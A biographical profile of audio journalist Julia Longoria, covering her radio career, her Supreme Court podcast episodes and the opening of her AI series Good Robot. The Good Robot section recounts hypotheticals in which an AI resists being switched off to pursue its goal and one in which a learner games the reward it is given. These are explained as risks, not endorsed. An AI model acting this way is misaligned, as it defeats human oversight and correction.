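# Julia Longoria: an audio journalist's work on the Supreme Court, American ideals and artificial intelligence

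## Career from Miami public radio to ProPublica

Julia Longoria is an American audio journalist from Miami, best known for her work on three podcasts. She joined *More Perfect*, a show about the United States Supreme Court, as a producer and later hosted it. In 2021 and 2022 she hosted *The Experiment*, a weekly show about American ideals. In 2025 she wrote and hosted *Good Robot*, a four-part series about artificial intelligence for the news site Vox. She is now a senior producer at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom.

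All three podcasts are narrative audio, in which a narrator tells reported stories through scenes and recorded voices rather than a studio conversation. The host narrates, the managing editor directs the journalism of the whole show, and a producer reports and assembles the episodes. Jessica Mendoza, who has worked as an editor and producer at the public radio network NPR, says a producer's duties include pitching and reporting ideas, booking guests, writing scripts, and cutting and scoring episodes. Longoria was both host and managing editor on *The Experiment* and again on *More Perfect*.

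### Miami and the WNYC newsroom

Longoria joined the constitutional debate team at Our Lady of Lourdes Academy, a Catholic high school in Miami. She recalls in Miami New Times' *Supreme Court Podcast More Perfect Has Deep Roots in Miami* that she read the Court's cases and thought about the "fascinating human stories trapped inside". She already hoped to tell stories about the law on the radio.

Longoria learned to edit sound at Brown University, where she became news director of the student station. She got into professional radio by cold-calling WLRN, the public station in Miami. She says in Hispanic Executive's *How Julia Longoria Creates Space for Storytelling* that the station had no internship but would take volunteers, so she lived with her parents and worked for free, a luxury she says many others could not afford. WLRN has since described her as a former intern. Frías and Ovalle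 Atkinson (2023), in *How Supreme Court drama and La Vaquita shaped the host of WNYC's 'More Perfect'*, mention two of her early pieces for the station, one about protests over the detainees at Guantanamo Bay and the other about the split identity of Farm Stores, a chain that many Latinos in Miami know only as La Vaquita, "the little cow". They trace her interest in contradictions to her move from a conservative Catholic school to a liberal Ivy League university.

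The volunteering helped her get an internship at WNYC, New York's public radio station, in 2011. On 2 September 2014, WNYC (2014) named her its first News Fellow. The station had created the fellowship with the Association of Independents in Radio for early-career journalists of diverse backgrounds. It paid for four months of general assignment reporting, and Longoria calls it her first full-time job in radio.

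On general assignment at WNYC, Longoria covered whatever the day required. The station's index of her work, *Julia Longoria*, lists twenty items between 18 September and 20 December 2014. She reported on Liberian New Yorkers during the Ebola outbreak, a Long Island school district that was teaching 160 immigrant teenagers in an old bus depot, and how Cuban Americans in Union City, New Jersey, reacted to the news that President Obama was changing US policy towards Cuba. She was one of two or three Spanish speakers in the newsroom and got some assignments because of it, such as covering the reaction of New York's Argentines when Pope Francis visited the city.

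Five of the twenty items are from a twelve-day period in December and concern the protests over Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had killed that summer. Longoria told Hispanic Executive that she collapsed in the newsroom after covering the protests. She had wanted a month to explore the views she had heard, but the station needed three minutes of tape immediately. She decided she did not have the personality to race other reporters for every story, and that she had "a slower narrative style".

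Longoria moved to slower work at *Only Human*, WNYC's health podcast, where the producers mentored her. WNYC's index lists only seven items for the ten months from late April 2016 to early March 2017. One profiles Paul Quinton, a scientist with cystic fibrosis whose research led to a breakthrough drug for the disease. Another is an experiment, run with scientists, on the biological effects of the 2016 election. A third follows a granddaughter looking for the roots of her grandmother's faith in Vicks VapoRub.

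Her Edward R. Murrow Award very probably dates from this period as well. The Radio Television Digital News Association gives these awards for broadcast and digital journalism. Longoria's employers mention hers without a year or a title, but ProPublica said when announcing her hiring that she won it in local public radio for her team's reporting. The Harlem Heat Project of 2016 best matches that description. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Harlem Heat Project*, WNYC, *Only Human* and several partners set out to measure heat and humidity inside Harlem homes. Local volunteers helped with the sensors and gathered news of the residents, while reporters followed the results over the summer. On 8 September 2016 WNYC published two of Longoria's stories on the subject. One explained how the city helps the neighbourhood stay cool, and the other compared current measures with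 those of 1896, when a young Theodore Roosevelt took part in the city's response to extreme heat.

"Harlem Heat" won the 2017 Murrow Award for Excellence in Innovation, according to WNYC's *Matthew Schuerman*, a biography of the journalist who oversaw the project. Radio Ink's *CBS, ABC, Westwood WTOP, WNYC Win Murrow's* (2017) confirms that WNYC won the national prize in that category among large-market stations. The project also won a regional Murrow that year, which New York Public Radio's *Other Awards* lists under Schuerman's name. Longoria's award may instead be the national Murrow that WNYC won for hard news in 2017, but her two stories and ProPublica's reference to a team suggest it was for "Harlem Heat". In either case, Vox's later description of her as a "Murrow Award winner" refers to a share in a group prize.

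### The New York Times and *Rabbit Hole*

Longoria produced and reported for *More Perfect* during 2017, then moved to The New York Times, where she was a producer on *The Daily*, the paper's news podcast, and on longer audio projects. ProPublica credits her with piloting special editions of *The Daily* and launching *Rabbit Hole*, a narrative series from the spring of 2020. *Rabbit Hole*, which came out about five years before *Good Robot*, is the earliest work on technology named in her employers' biographies of her.

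Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, presented *Rabbit Hole*, which he describes in the show as being about "what the internet is doing to us". Most of the early evidence comes from YouTube, whose recommendation software picks videos that will keep a person watching. Roose wanted to know where that leads. The first three episodes follow a young man called Caleb Cain. According to Podcast Review, Cain gave the Times four years of his YouTube watch history, and the journalists used it to trace how a mild supporter of Barack Obama became radicalised by way of conservative videos. Such a log is better evidence than memory, since people reconstruct their own conversions after the fact. But it covers only one man, so it doesn't show how many other viewers took the same path or turned back halfway.

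The series then moves from the viewer to YouTube itself. In the fourth episode, Roose visits the company and interviews Susan Wojcicki, its chief executive at the time, whom The New York Times' *Rabbit Hole* describes as "the woman trying to change it". The fifth episode is about an outsider who "came to rule the internet". The last two are about believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory, and the final one, which Radioline's *Rabbit Hole* dates to 4 June 2020, follows a single believer "through faith and loss".

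Longoria worked on *Rabbit Hole* as part of a production team with Andy Mills, Larissa Anderson, Sindhu Gnanasambandan and Wendy Dorr, though "launched" could suggest that the series was her creation. New York Public Radio's *The Atlantic and WNYC Studios announce new podcast, The Experiment* (2020) describes her more plainly as a producer for *The Daily* and for other projects "including Rabbit Hole". Roose, the columnist, provided the questions and the voice. *Rabbit Hole* is therefore good evidence that she had worked on a long story about software and belief well before she took up AI, but rather weak evidence of what she thought about software or belief.

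### Host, managing editor and the move to Vox

In her next job, Longoria became the host of *The Experiment*, which The Atlantic and WNYC Studios announced on 24 November 2020. The show ran from January 2021 to 2 June 2022. By the autumn of 2021 she was also its managing editor, as the Alaska Teen Media Institute noted when its young producers interviewed her about her career.

Longoria co-created *The Experiment* with others and was its host. She is the only host named in the 2020 announcement and in the WNYC Studios staff list, which lists Tracie Hunte as reporter. People sometimes mistakenly describe Longoria as one of two equal hosts, probably because ProPublica's phrase "co-created and hosted" is easily shortened to "co-hosted".

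After *The Experiment* ended, Longoria returned to *More Perfect* as host and managing editor for the season that WNYC released between May and August 2023. While preparing it, she told Hispanic Executive that she was learning how much she loved making a place where producers could "learn and grow and create their own stories". On her website, she says she enjoys being "a doula" for other people's work slightly more than doing her own reporting and writing. She also offers story editing, voice coaching and sound design there, and says she has taught audio journalism at Berkeley.

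On 5 March 2025, Vox announced that *Good Robot* would begin on 12 March and run for two weeks on *Unexplainable*, its science podcast, and that Longoria would become a permanent co-host of that podcast with Noam Hassenfeld, Byrd Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott (Vox, 2025). Her full title was host and editorial director. Vox had used a similar title before. Podnews' *Sean Rameswaram Promoted to Creative Director of Vox Audio* reports that the company was hiring an editorial director to oversee all its explanatory audio, including *Unexplainable*. ProPublica ties Longoria's title to *Unexplainable* alone, which suggests a narrower job.

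Vox's *Unexplainable* covers questions that science has not settled. The team promises to take listeners "right up to the edge of what we know" and past it, with new episodes on Mondays and Wednesdays. Most run about 15 to 35 minutes. During Longoria's time on the show, subjects included rogue waves, how beavers know to build dams, why pregnancy makes so many people sick, and whether climate change is making hurricanes worse. Some episodes dealt more with public debate, such as one on fluoride in drinking water after Florida banned it and another with Francis Collins on leaving the National Institutes of Health. A series on AI was longer than the show's usual episodes, but the subject suited a podcast about open questions.

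Longoria no longer works at Vox. Descriptions of *Unexplainable* that list her among its four-person team date from 2025.

### ProPublica and *Paper Trail*

ProPublica had wanted its own podcast for some time. It had made shows with partners, including *Trump, Inc.* with WNYC. In 2025 it chose Jessica Lussenhop, a reporter who had spent four years on its Midwest team, to host a weekly show, and she started in October. In early 2026 it announced that it had hired Longoria as senior producer, with Gabrielle Berbey and Sabby Robinson as producers, to develop the show with Lussenhop and the executive producer, Katherine Wells.

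The podcast, *Paper Trail*, launched on 14 May 2026 in partnership with the public media company PRX. It opened with an investigation of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had let banned foreign factories keep sending generic drugs to the United States. According to Schnuer's *ProPublica's new podcast dives deep into its own reporting*, Lussenhop usually sits down with a ProPublica reporter to go through an investigation the newsroom has already published, including how the reporter got the story. The team picks stories with a strong narrative or a reporter who tells them well, and favours those with recordings to play. Lussenhop wants the podcast to feel like talking about the news with a friend at a bar.

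That makes *Paper Trail* something of a hybrid, closer to a studio conversation than anything Longoria had hosted. She also works off the microphone. Lussenhop says that when she wanders too far into the technicalities of journalism during a recording, the producers tap her on the shoulder and tell her to pull up the plane. ProPublica's *Julia Longoria* gives Longoria's title as Senior Producer, Audio, and lists under her name the 15 October episode presented by Berg (2026), *Susan Collins and the Case of the Disappearing FBI Probe*.

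Longoria already knew most of the people around her at ProPublica. Berbey, who joined in January 2026, had worked with her on three earlier shows. She had been an associate producer on *The Experiment*, where she led the reporting for a series on the meatpacking industry, and then a producer on *More Perfect*, where she led the coverage of abortion bans. At Vox, Berbey writes, she was the lead producer of *Good Robot*, so the credit for that show is not Longoria's alone. Berbey also produced the daily news show *Today, Explained*.

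Wells had followed a similar route at a more senior level, through The Atlantic and then Vox. By January 2023 Wells was Vox's executive director for audio, as Ahmed (2023) reported for the trade site Talking Biz News, and is now ProPublica's executive producer for audio, leading the team that Longoria joined. David Herman, the sound designer of *Paper Trail*, did the same job on *The Experiment*. Sean Rameswaram, who helped extend Vox's audio style to the science show *Unexplainable* before Longoria joined it, had earlier been a correspondent on *More Perfect*, according to WNYC Studios' *Sean Rameswaram*. Berbey produced *The Experiment*, *More Perfect* and *Good Robot*, which Longoria hosted, and both now produce *Paper Trail*, which Lussenhop hosts.

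## Stories about the Supreme Court and American ideals

In her stories about the law, Longoria usually starts with a person who wants something concrete, such as an elk, a job or a beer, and follows that person's case to a legal rule. She explains the rule when the story needs it, then shows how it affects people now, often people who have never heard of the case. A judge writing a Supreme Court opinion does almost the reverse, cutting the facts down to what the legal question requires. Longoria told Miami New Times that few Americans understand the language of the opinions, and that journalists should examine the Court as rigorously as they do the rest of government.

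Radiolab, a WNYC show that explains ideas through stories, used this method before Longoria did. Its episode "Adoptive Couple v. Baby Girl" covered a Supreme Court case about the custody of a three-year-old girl. According to WNYC's *More Perfect*, that episode inspired the podcast.

### Beer and equal protection on the original *More Perfect*

Jad Abumrad, the host of Radiolab, created *More Perfect* and presented its first three seasons. New York Public Radio's *WNYC Studios introduces a new season of MORE PERFECT* (2023) wrongly dates the show's debut to 2017, perhaps because the second season began on 2 October 2017. WNYC (2016) announced the launch on 2 June 2016, and WNYC's *Cruel and Unusual* (2016) gives the same date for the first episode, on the death penalty. The launch announcement names Abumrad and five colleagues but not Longoria, so when New York Public Radio later called her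 one of the "original" producers, it must have meant the show's original run rather than the founding team.

"Sex Appeal" (2017) is the only episode from those years that can be firmly credited to Longoria as a reporter. WNYC's descriptions of the other episodes don't credit reporters, so she may have reported more of them. She ran "Sex Appeal" again on *The Experiment* as WNYC Studios' *How RBG Became 'Notorious'*.

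The story is about how Ruth Bader Ginsburg, as a lawyer in the 1970s, got the Supreme Court to take sex discrimination seriously. The Fourteenth Amendment promises every person the equal protection of the laws. The Court demanded a compelling reason from any government that treated people differently by race, a test called strict scrutiny, but it accepted almost any reason for laws that treated women differently. The Equal Rights Amendment would have changed that, but it stalled three states short of the 38 it needed. Ginsburg, who ran the Women's Rights Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tried to get the same result from the Fourteenth Amendment, using cases that nine male justices could sympathise with.

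One of those cases challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, on the grounds that young men crashed more cars. Curtis Craig, a fraternity member at Oklahoma State, thought this was extremely unfair. Longoria compares his case to a Trojan horse. It appeared to be about men, but the law also assumed that women were delicate and well behaved, and legislators had used the same assumption to keep women out of bars and courtrooms. The Court struck down the law in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) and adopted a test for sex discrimination that is tougher than the old one but weaker than the strict scrutiny Ginsburg wanted. Craig had turned 21 by then, and the case survived only because a beer seller, Carolyn Whitener, had sued alongside him.

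In this episode the law still comes before the person. Longoria begins by asking Abumrad how often the word "sex" appears in the Constitution (once), and doesn't introduce Craig until well into the story. Abumrad stands in for the listener and interrupts whenever something puzzles him. Longoria had no such partner on her own shows, where she tended to introduce people sooner.

### *The Experiment* and the "zone of death"

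The first episode of *The Experiment*, "The Loophole", came out on 4 February 2021, slightly later than the announced January launch. Another WNYC show, *On the Media*, also sent the episode to its listeners as WNYC Studios' *OTM Presents*. Longoria promised in New York Public Radio's *The Experiment* (2021) to ask "big legal and governmental questions through small, personal stories".

The story begins with a phone call to Mike Belderrain, a Montana hunter who says that in 2005 he was rowdy and beat people up. That December, he stood about 100 feet inside Yellowstone National Park, where hunting is illegal, and shot the biggest bull elk he had ever seen. He took the head and left the carcass. Longoria says early on that the elk led him into a hole in the Constitution, but she explains what she means only after the hunt.

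Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University, had described the loophole earlier that year in "The Perfect Crime", an article about a hypothetical murder in the Idaho part of Yellowstone.

1. Idaho cannot prosecute, because the federal government alone has criminal jurisdiction in the park. The case has to go to a federal court.
2. Article III of the Constitution requires the trial to take place in the state where the crime happened, which is Idaho.
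3. The Sixth Amendment entitles the defendant to a jury from both the state and the federal judicial district of the crime.
4. Congress put the whole of Yellowstone in the district of Wyoming, including the strips of the park that lie in Idaho and Montana.
5. The jurors must therefore live in Idaho and also in the district of Wyoming. The only land that meets both conditions is the Idaho strip, about 50 square miles, and nobody lives there.

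A defendant who insists on a lawful jury can't have one, and without a jury there can be no trial. The argument has limits that Longoria doesn't mention. Petty offences carry no right to a jury, so a judge could still try those, and it is far from certain that a court would let a murderer go. Kalt is more careful than the narration in his abstract, quoted in *Getting Away with Murder in Yellowstone National Park’s “Zone of Death”* (Kinsella, 2026), where he writes only that one "might" be able to commit felonies there with impunity.

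Congress could close the loophole with a short statute moving the Idaho strip into the district of Idaho. Kalt wrote to the Department of Justice, the US Attorney's Office in Wyoming and congressional staff, without success. Then the novelist C. J. Box used the loophole as the plot of a thriller, *Free Fire*, and Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming read it. Enzi wrote to the attorney general in February 2007, but he had dropped the matter by May because officials had assured him that they would prosecute anyway and had suggested that the courts would allow it. Kalt complains that Congress always finds time to rename post offices, and Longoria adds that the last bill Enzi introduced was to rename one.

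Belderrain's case is the only test the theory has had. His lawyer argued that the court could not find a jury in the right part of the park. The judge, in Kalt's paraphrase, called the argument interesting but esoteric and refused to free him. Belderrain then pleaded guilty, accepted four years in prison instead of a possible seven, and agreed never to appeal on this ground, so no higher court ruled on it. He shot the elk from the Montana part of the park, where a few people live, so a court might in principle have assembled a jury. The episode's plot follows Belderrain, but his case tests a weaker version of the problem than a crime in the Idaho part would.

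For the present-day part, Longoria turns to Ed Yong, who was covering the Covid-19 pandemic for The Atlantic. Yong thinks both the loophole and the pandemic show a country too sure of its own greatness to prepare for unlikely disasters. He concedes that the loophole threatens a few people at most, while a pandemic threatens everyone. This weakens the comparison somewhat, since a legislature that ignores a tiny risk may simply have sensible priorities. Still, Kalt's complaint has lasted. Kinsella was writing about the loophole in June 2026, after the hosts of a legal podcast had discussed it.

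Other episodes of *The Experiment* connected law and personal life more loosely. The second episode told the history of the Voting Rights Act alongside the life of *The Atlantic* editor Vann R. Newkirk II's mother, who was born the year before Congress passed the act and died at the end of 2020. Longoria drew on her own family for "Just Put Some Vicks on It", the episode of 24 February 2022. WNYC describes it as starting from her grandmother's obsession with Vicks VapoRub, which Longoria had already explored for *Only Human*, and leading back to Cuba before the revolution.

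### Al Smith and the law of religious exemptions

*More Perfect* returned on 11 May 2023 with a 12-episode season that included updates of some old episodes. Longoria thought most people had already decided the Court was either saving the country or ruining it. She told New York Public Radio that she wanted to "pay close attention, ask hard questions, and unearth the personal dramas" behind its decisions. In the WNYC Studios trailer, she visits a high-school constitution team in Denver. One student objects to unelected people making decisions for citizens, then realises while talking that elections would make the justices political.

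The season opened with a case Longoria had first read about at school. In Central Florida Public Media's *'More Perfect' podcast looks at the human dramas behind big Supreme Court* (2023), she says that as a Catholic used to wine at Mass, she found it odd that the Court would not protect a man who took peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a religious ceremony. The man, Al Smith, had died in 2014, but Garrett Epps, a law professor at the University of Oregon, had recorded hours of interviews with him in the 1990s. Smith therefore tells much of the story himself in WNYC Studios' *The Supreme Court v. Peyote*.

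Smith belonged to the Klamath people of southern Oregon. When he was about seven, the authorities took him from his home and put him in the first of several Catholic boarding schools, part of a government effort to cut Native children off from their traditions. He drank heavily until he got sober in 1957, and later travelled the country helping other Native people get sober. Through that work he learned of the Native American Church, whose sacrament is peyote. He hesitated for a long time, because he took no drugs and because the church was not part of his family's tradition. Elders and friends told him that peyote was a medicine.

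Smith later became a counsellor at a recovery centre in Oregon. The centre fired a white colleague, Galen Black, for taking peyote at a ceremony, and Smith's boss warned him not to do the same. Smith went to a ceremony on a Saturday night, admitted it on the Monday and lost his job. Oregon refused both men unemployment benefits, citing misconduct at work.

As the law then stood, Smith had a good claim. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Court had sided with Adele Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist who lost her factory job for refusing to work on Saturdays and was then denied unemployment benefits. After that, a government that burdened someone's religion had to show that it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its goal. Smith won in the Oregon Supreme Court.

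Days before the hearing in Washington, leaders of the Native American Church began phoning Smith at night to ask him to drop the case. Steven Moore of the Native American Rights Fund, which represented them, feared that a defeat would encourage states to suppress the ceremonies of some 250,000 people. The fund negotiated a settlement under which Smith would give up his benefits and his earlier victory. Smith refused because he didn't want his children to grow up hearing that he had sold out.

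The Supreme Court heard the argument on 6 November 1989, according to its official transcript, *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Alfred L. Smith* (1989). Justice John Paul Stevens asked whether Oregon could also ban communion wine. Smith's lawyer replied that if Native Americans ran the country, alcohol might be the prohibited drug and peyote legal. Smith felt like "a bump on the log" during the argument.

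He lost in 1990. In an opinion that went well beyond unemployment benefits, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies to everybody, even if the law happens to forbid part of their religion, and that the government needs no compelling reason for such a law. Otherwise, Scalia argued, each believer would become a law unto himself and could claim exemption from taxes, military service or vaccination. He accepted that small faiths would do worse than large ones in the legislature and called this an unavoidable consequence of democracy.

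Longoria says that the decision was 6–3 and that it ended the *Sherbert* test, but both statements are a little too simple. Six justices agreed that Smith should lose, but only five accepted the new rule. Sandra Day O'Connor would have kept the old test and ruled for Oregon under it. Scalia also kept *Sherbert* for cases in which officials can already grant individual exceptions, which became important later.

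Congress tried to restore the old test for everyone in 1993, but the Court held four years later that Congress could not impose it on the states. In 1994 Congress made the traditional ceremonial use of peyote by Native Americans legal throughout the country, which gave the church the protection that Smith had failed to win in court. Epps says in the episode that Congress has a better record of protecting minorities than the Court.

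By 2023 the people asking for exemptions were mostly from majority religions. A Colorado baker and a wedding-website designer did not want to work on same-sex weddings, and a Catholic foster agency in Philadelphia would not certify same-sex couples. Bans on discrimination are general laws, so under *Smith* these objectors should lose. The Court ruled for the baker because Colorado officials had shown hostility to his religion, and for the agency because the city's contract allowed exceptions and so was not general. It left *Smith* in place both times. Justice Samuel Alito wanted to overturn it, while Amy Coney Barrett asked what would replace it. In the episode, Dan Mach of the ACLU, who thinks *Smith* was wrong, suggests asking whom an exemption harms. Smith's peyote use harmed nobody else, whereas a business that turns a couple away harms them.

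Longoria's framing of the website case, *303 Creative v. Elenis*, is misleading. She presents the designer as another believer seeking a religious exemption from the law. That fits the politics of the case, but the Court had agreed to consider only the free speech question and had declined to reconsider *Smith*. The case was still pending when the episode came out. On 30 June 2023, the Court ruled 6–3 for the designer on free speech grounds.

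Epps's own book on the case, *Peyote vs. the State*, shows what Longoria left out by focusing on Smith. It follows both Smith and Dave Frohnmayer, Oregon's attorney general, through a six-year conflict. Frohnmayer was planning to run for governor and seeking care for his desperately ill daughters, but in the podcast he is just a voice in the courtroom. The book also covers the two times the case reached the Supreme Court, while Longoria covers only the second. The first time, in 1988, the justices sent the case back to find out whether Oregon's drug law covered religious use, which is how a dispute over benefits led to a ruling about criminal law. Longoria is fairer to the church, letting Moore explain why he wanted to stop the case and telling him that Smith's family remembers the settlement talks differently. The Microdose's *Indigenous peyote use*, an interview with Moore, cites the episode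 for this dispute.

### Clarence Thomas and the viability line

In the second episode, WNYC Studios' *Clarence X*, Longoria applies the method to Justice Clarence Thomas, asking what he thinks he is doing when he votes against affirmative action. Her answer goes back to 1968, when Thomas was training for the priesthood and heard a fellow seminarian say he hoped Martin Luther King would die of his wounds. Thomas left for the College of the Holy Cross, where he played records of Malcolm X's speeches until he knew them by heart.

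Malcolm X compared the open racist to a wolf and the white liberal to a fox, who acts friendly towards the lamb and then eats it. Corey Robin, a political scientist who has written a book on Clarence Thomas, finds the same view of white liberals in Thomas's 2003 dissent on admissions at the University of Michigan's law school. In Robin's reading, Thomas's villain is the white administrator who wants the school to stay exclusive and also look diverse. Stephen F. Smith, a former clerk to Thomas, had made a similar argument in an article called "Clarence X". He says he sent it to Thomas, who signed his reply with that name.

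This explains Thomas's reasoning better than his votes. Smith acknowledges that the other conservatives vote the same way on race without joining what Thomas writes, so Malcolm X's influence can't account for much of the outcome. Angela Onwuachi-Willig, dean of Boston University's law school, shares some of Thomas's premises but thinks he is wrong, because a place at an elite school can launch a career. She also points out on air that they haven't talked about Anita Hill, who accused Thomas of sexual harassment. Longoria says the allegations could fill another series and moves on. She relies heavily on Thomas's speeches, so the portrait is strongest on how he sees himself. Six weeks after it came out, Thomas was in the majority that ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

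Gabrielle Berbey reported the season's abortion story, which Longoria hosted in two parts on 1 and 8 June. WNYC Studios' *Part 1* begins in 2014 with a woman called Margot, whose doctors found 22 weeks into her pregnancy that her baby's brain was not developing normally. A scan a month later would show how serious the condition was, but her hospital in Michigan would not perform an abortion after 24 weeks. That limit stemmed from *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which let states ban abortion from viability, the point when a fetus could survive outside the womb.

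Berbey then looks for the person who chose that point. In the 1,576 boxes of papers that Justice Harry Blackmun left to the Library of Congress, she finds a note in which his clerk George Frampton proposed it. Blackmun at first preferred 12 weeks and told his colleagues that any such line was arbitrary. Others favoured viability, which Judge Jon Newman had just used in a lower court. Newman tells Berbey that picking lines is what judges do. Frampton says he no longer thinks viability makes the most sense. The Court abandoned the viability line in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), after a hearing in which the word came up 111 times.

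The archival notes and drafts are excellent evidence because they show the justices bargaining over a date. Margot's experience is harder to generalise from because it shows the line at its harshest, and only about 1 per cent of abortions in the United States take place at 21 weeks or later. The line protected most women who wanted an abortion, as Longoria acknowledges in her narration.

The person at the centre of a Supreme Court story has often been chosen by a lawyer or an activist. "The Imperfect Plaintiffs", an episode from the first season, was about Edward Blum, a former stockbroker who matches plaintiffs to the cases he wants the Court to hear. Ginsburg picked students who wanted to buy beer for similar reasons. A journalist who builds a story around a plaintiff may adopt the lawyers' choice of central character along with the facts. Longoria guards against this by interviewing opponents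 too, and she told Miami New Times that she wants people to disagree with her. This works well in the Smith and Thomas episodes, but less well in "The Loophole", because Enzi declined to be interviewed and nobody from the Department of Justice explains why the department was so relaxed.

### Reception and the end of both shows

*More Perfect* earned its best-known honours in Abumrad's time. Sarah Larson of The New Yorker put it among her best podcasts of 2017, the year of "Sex Appeal", and in 2018 it won a Webby Award for sound design and original music. The 2023 season got its warmest praise from Robin (2023), who called the Thomas episode "a triumph of narrative journalism" in *We’re slowly moving past the clichés of Clarence Thomas*. He was a guest in the episode and loved working with Longoria, so he is not an independent critic. Ideastream (2024), a public broadcaster in Ohio, scheduled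 the Smith episode for 27 February 2024 in a five-part radio series taken from the show, which is a better sign of the season's standing.

*The Experiment* ended on 2 June 2022 with an episode in which the team revisited people from earlier stories. WNYC's notes for the show don't include a reason for ending it. Six weeks later, WNYC announced that *More Perfect* would return with Longoria as host, and several of her colleagues moved with her.

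*More Perfect* ended in 2023. During its last season, Miami New Times said another would follow later that year. It never came, probably because New York Public Radio laid off staff that autumn. The podcast's feed remained in occasional use. TuneIn lists a repeat of the last season's episode on Justice David Souter on 9 May 2025, after his death, and a preview of another series, *The Harvard Plan*, that November.

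## What Good Robot reports about the people shaping AI

*Good Robot* is about a disagreement among people who know AI well. Some fear a machine that could end human life, while others point to the harm that ordinary software already does. Vox announced the series as a history of the technology and of the ideologies of the people making it. The podcast directory Podm8 dates the four episodes to 12, 15, 19 and 22 March 2025.

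David Herman composed the score for the series, and Diane Hodson and Katherine Wells edited it. In the credits of the first episode, Berbey thanks Tom Chivers, whose book on the rationalists was an early inspiration.

### Episode 1: the rationalists and the paperclip maximizer

Longoria begins with the rationalists, the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the blog LessWrong. Hundreds of them gathered in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 for an event called LessOnline. She wants to know why some people fear an AI apocalypse, and they keep bringing up a thought experiment called the paperclip maximizer, which she recounts at the start of the episode. TED's podcast network later shared the episode with its listeners as The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025).

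1. People build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. They give it one goal, to make paperclips.
2. It learns to make them out of anything.
3. People try to switch it off. A machine that is off makes no paperclips, so it resists.
4. It wins, because it can foresee whatever they try.
5. It turns the whole galaxy into paperclips, people included.

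The machine does not hate anyone, and one rationalist tells Longoria that it would understand love but not care about it. The wider argument depends mostly on the third step, because that step applies to almost any goal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it more briefly on the podcast Making Sense: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." A machine with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no survival instinct. There also would not always be a single switch to guard. A guest on Clearer Thinking, another podcast, points out that hobbyists around the world already run AI models on their own computers.

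Longoria credits Yudkowsky with helping to come up with the paperclip story and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with helping to popularise it. This understates Bostrom's role. He published the best-known early version in his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", where he used it to argue that great intelligence can serve any goal, however silly, so the designers of a superintelligence should give it a benevolent one. Yudkowsky was writing about the same problem at the time, and it is unclear which of them thought of paperclips first.

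Yudkowsky has since complained that people draw the wrong lesson from the story. In Longoria's version, somebody asks for paperclips and gets far too many. Yudkowsky says he had in mind a machine whose makers wanted something else entirely, but whose training left it wanting some tiny, worthless shape that happened to look like a paperclip. A better instruction might fix the problem in Longoria's version, but it wouldn't help if nobody knows how to make a machine want what they ask for. Soares takes this second view on Making Sense, where he says that nobody is close to being able to give such systems any goal that they would keep after becoming superintelligent.

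Longoria addresses this problem more directly with a story from Brian Christian, a writer who is not a rationalist. A little girl sweeps up some dirt and her father praises her. She then tips the dirt back on the floor and sweeps it up again for more praise. Her father wanted her to clean the floor, but his praise had taught her to seek praise instead.

#### Yudkowsky's two claims

As in her legal stories, Longoria uses one person's experience to explain an idea, in this case that of Kelsey Piper, a writer for Future Perfect, the Vox section on neglected problems of large consequence. At 15, Piper read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial by Yudkowsky in which Harry grows up with kind, scientific parents and sets out to fix everything wrong with the world. The serial led Piper to LessWrong, as Yudkowsky hoped it would lead readers, where he wrote about mistakes in people's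 thinking and how to correct them.

Longoria asks Piper to explain the fear of AI without thought experiments, and Piper reduces Yudkowsky's case to two claims. The first is that people can build an AI smarter than humans, perhaps within our lifetimes, and it will change the world. The second is that getting it right is extraordinarily difficult and things are likely to go wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build one until somebody has worked out how to do it safely.

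He once believed only the first claim. In 1996, aged 17, he wrote that he was fed up with dictatorships and world hunger, and he thought a superintelligent AI could end them. He changed his mind at about 20, while researching how to build one.

Longoria argues that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accepted the first claim and missed the part about not building it yet. Her evidence on Musk is rather thin. She infers from a joke he shared with the musician Grimes, about another thought experiment from LessWrong, that he reads Yudkowsky. She also quotes his 2014 tweet that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but leaves out the beginning, in which he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so he may well have got the idea from Bostrom.

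The evidence on Altman is better. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Longoria calls Yudkowsky OpenAI's "original inspiration", which is a little stronger than what Altman said. She is right that Altman raised the possibility of a Nobel Peace Prize for Yudkowsky, and that this was slightly cruel, since Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI is heading for catastrophe.

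Still, Altman had considered the second claim. In the same exchange he said that the safest course was probably for powerful AI to arrive soon and improve slowly, giving people time to adjust. In the clips that Longoria plays, Musk says he helped create OpenAI so that AI would arrive "in a good way", and Altman talks about how to govern it and make it safe. Both men seem to have agreed that there was at least some danger but drawn the opposite conclusion, that careful people should build AI first. Longoria mentions this reasoning in passing when she says that one way to make sure superintelligence went safely was to try to build it.

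Yudkowsky answers that careful people don't know how to do it either. When Longoria approaches him on the third day of LessOnline, he tells her that if anyone builds a superintelligence under anything like present conditions, "everyone will die". He later wrote a book with Soares under a similar title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares discusses with Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*.

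#### How OpenAI's models work

OpenAI's main products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "On Monday I went to the grocery", the model will probably continue with "store". These models are neural networks, made of simple connected units loosely based on brain cells, and training changes the strength of the connections. Technologists call this deep learning. OpenAI bet that it could get much more intelligence by spending more money on a bigger network and more text.

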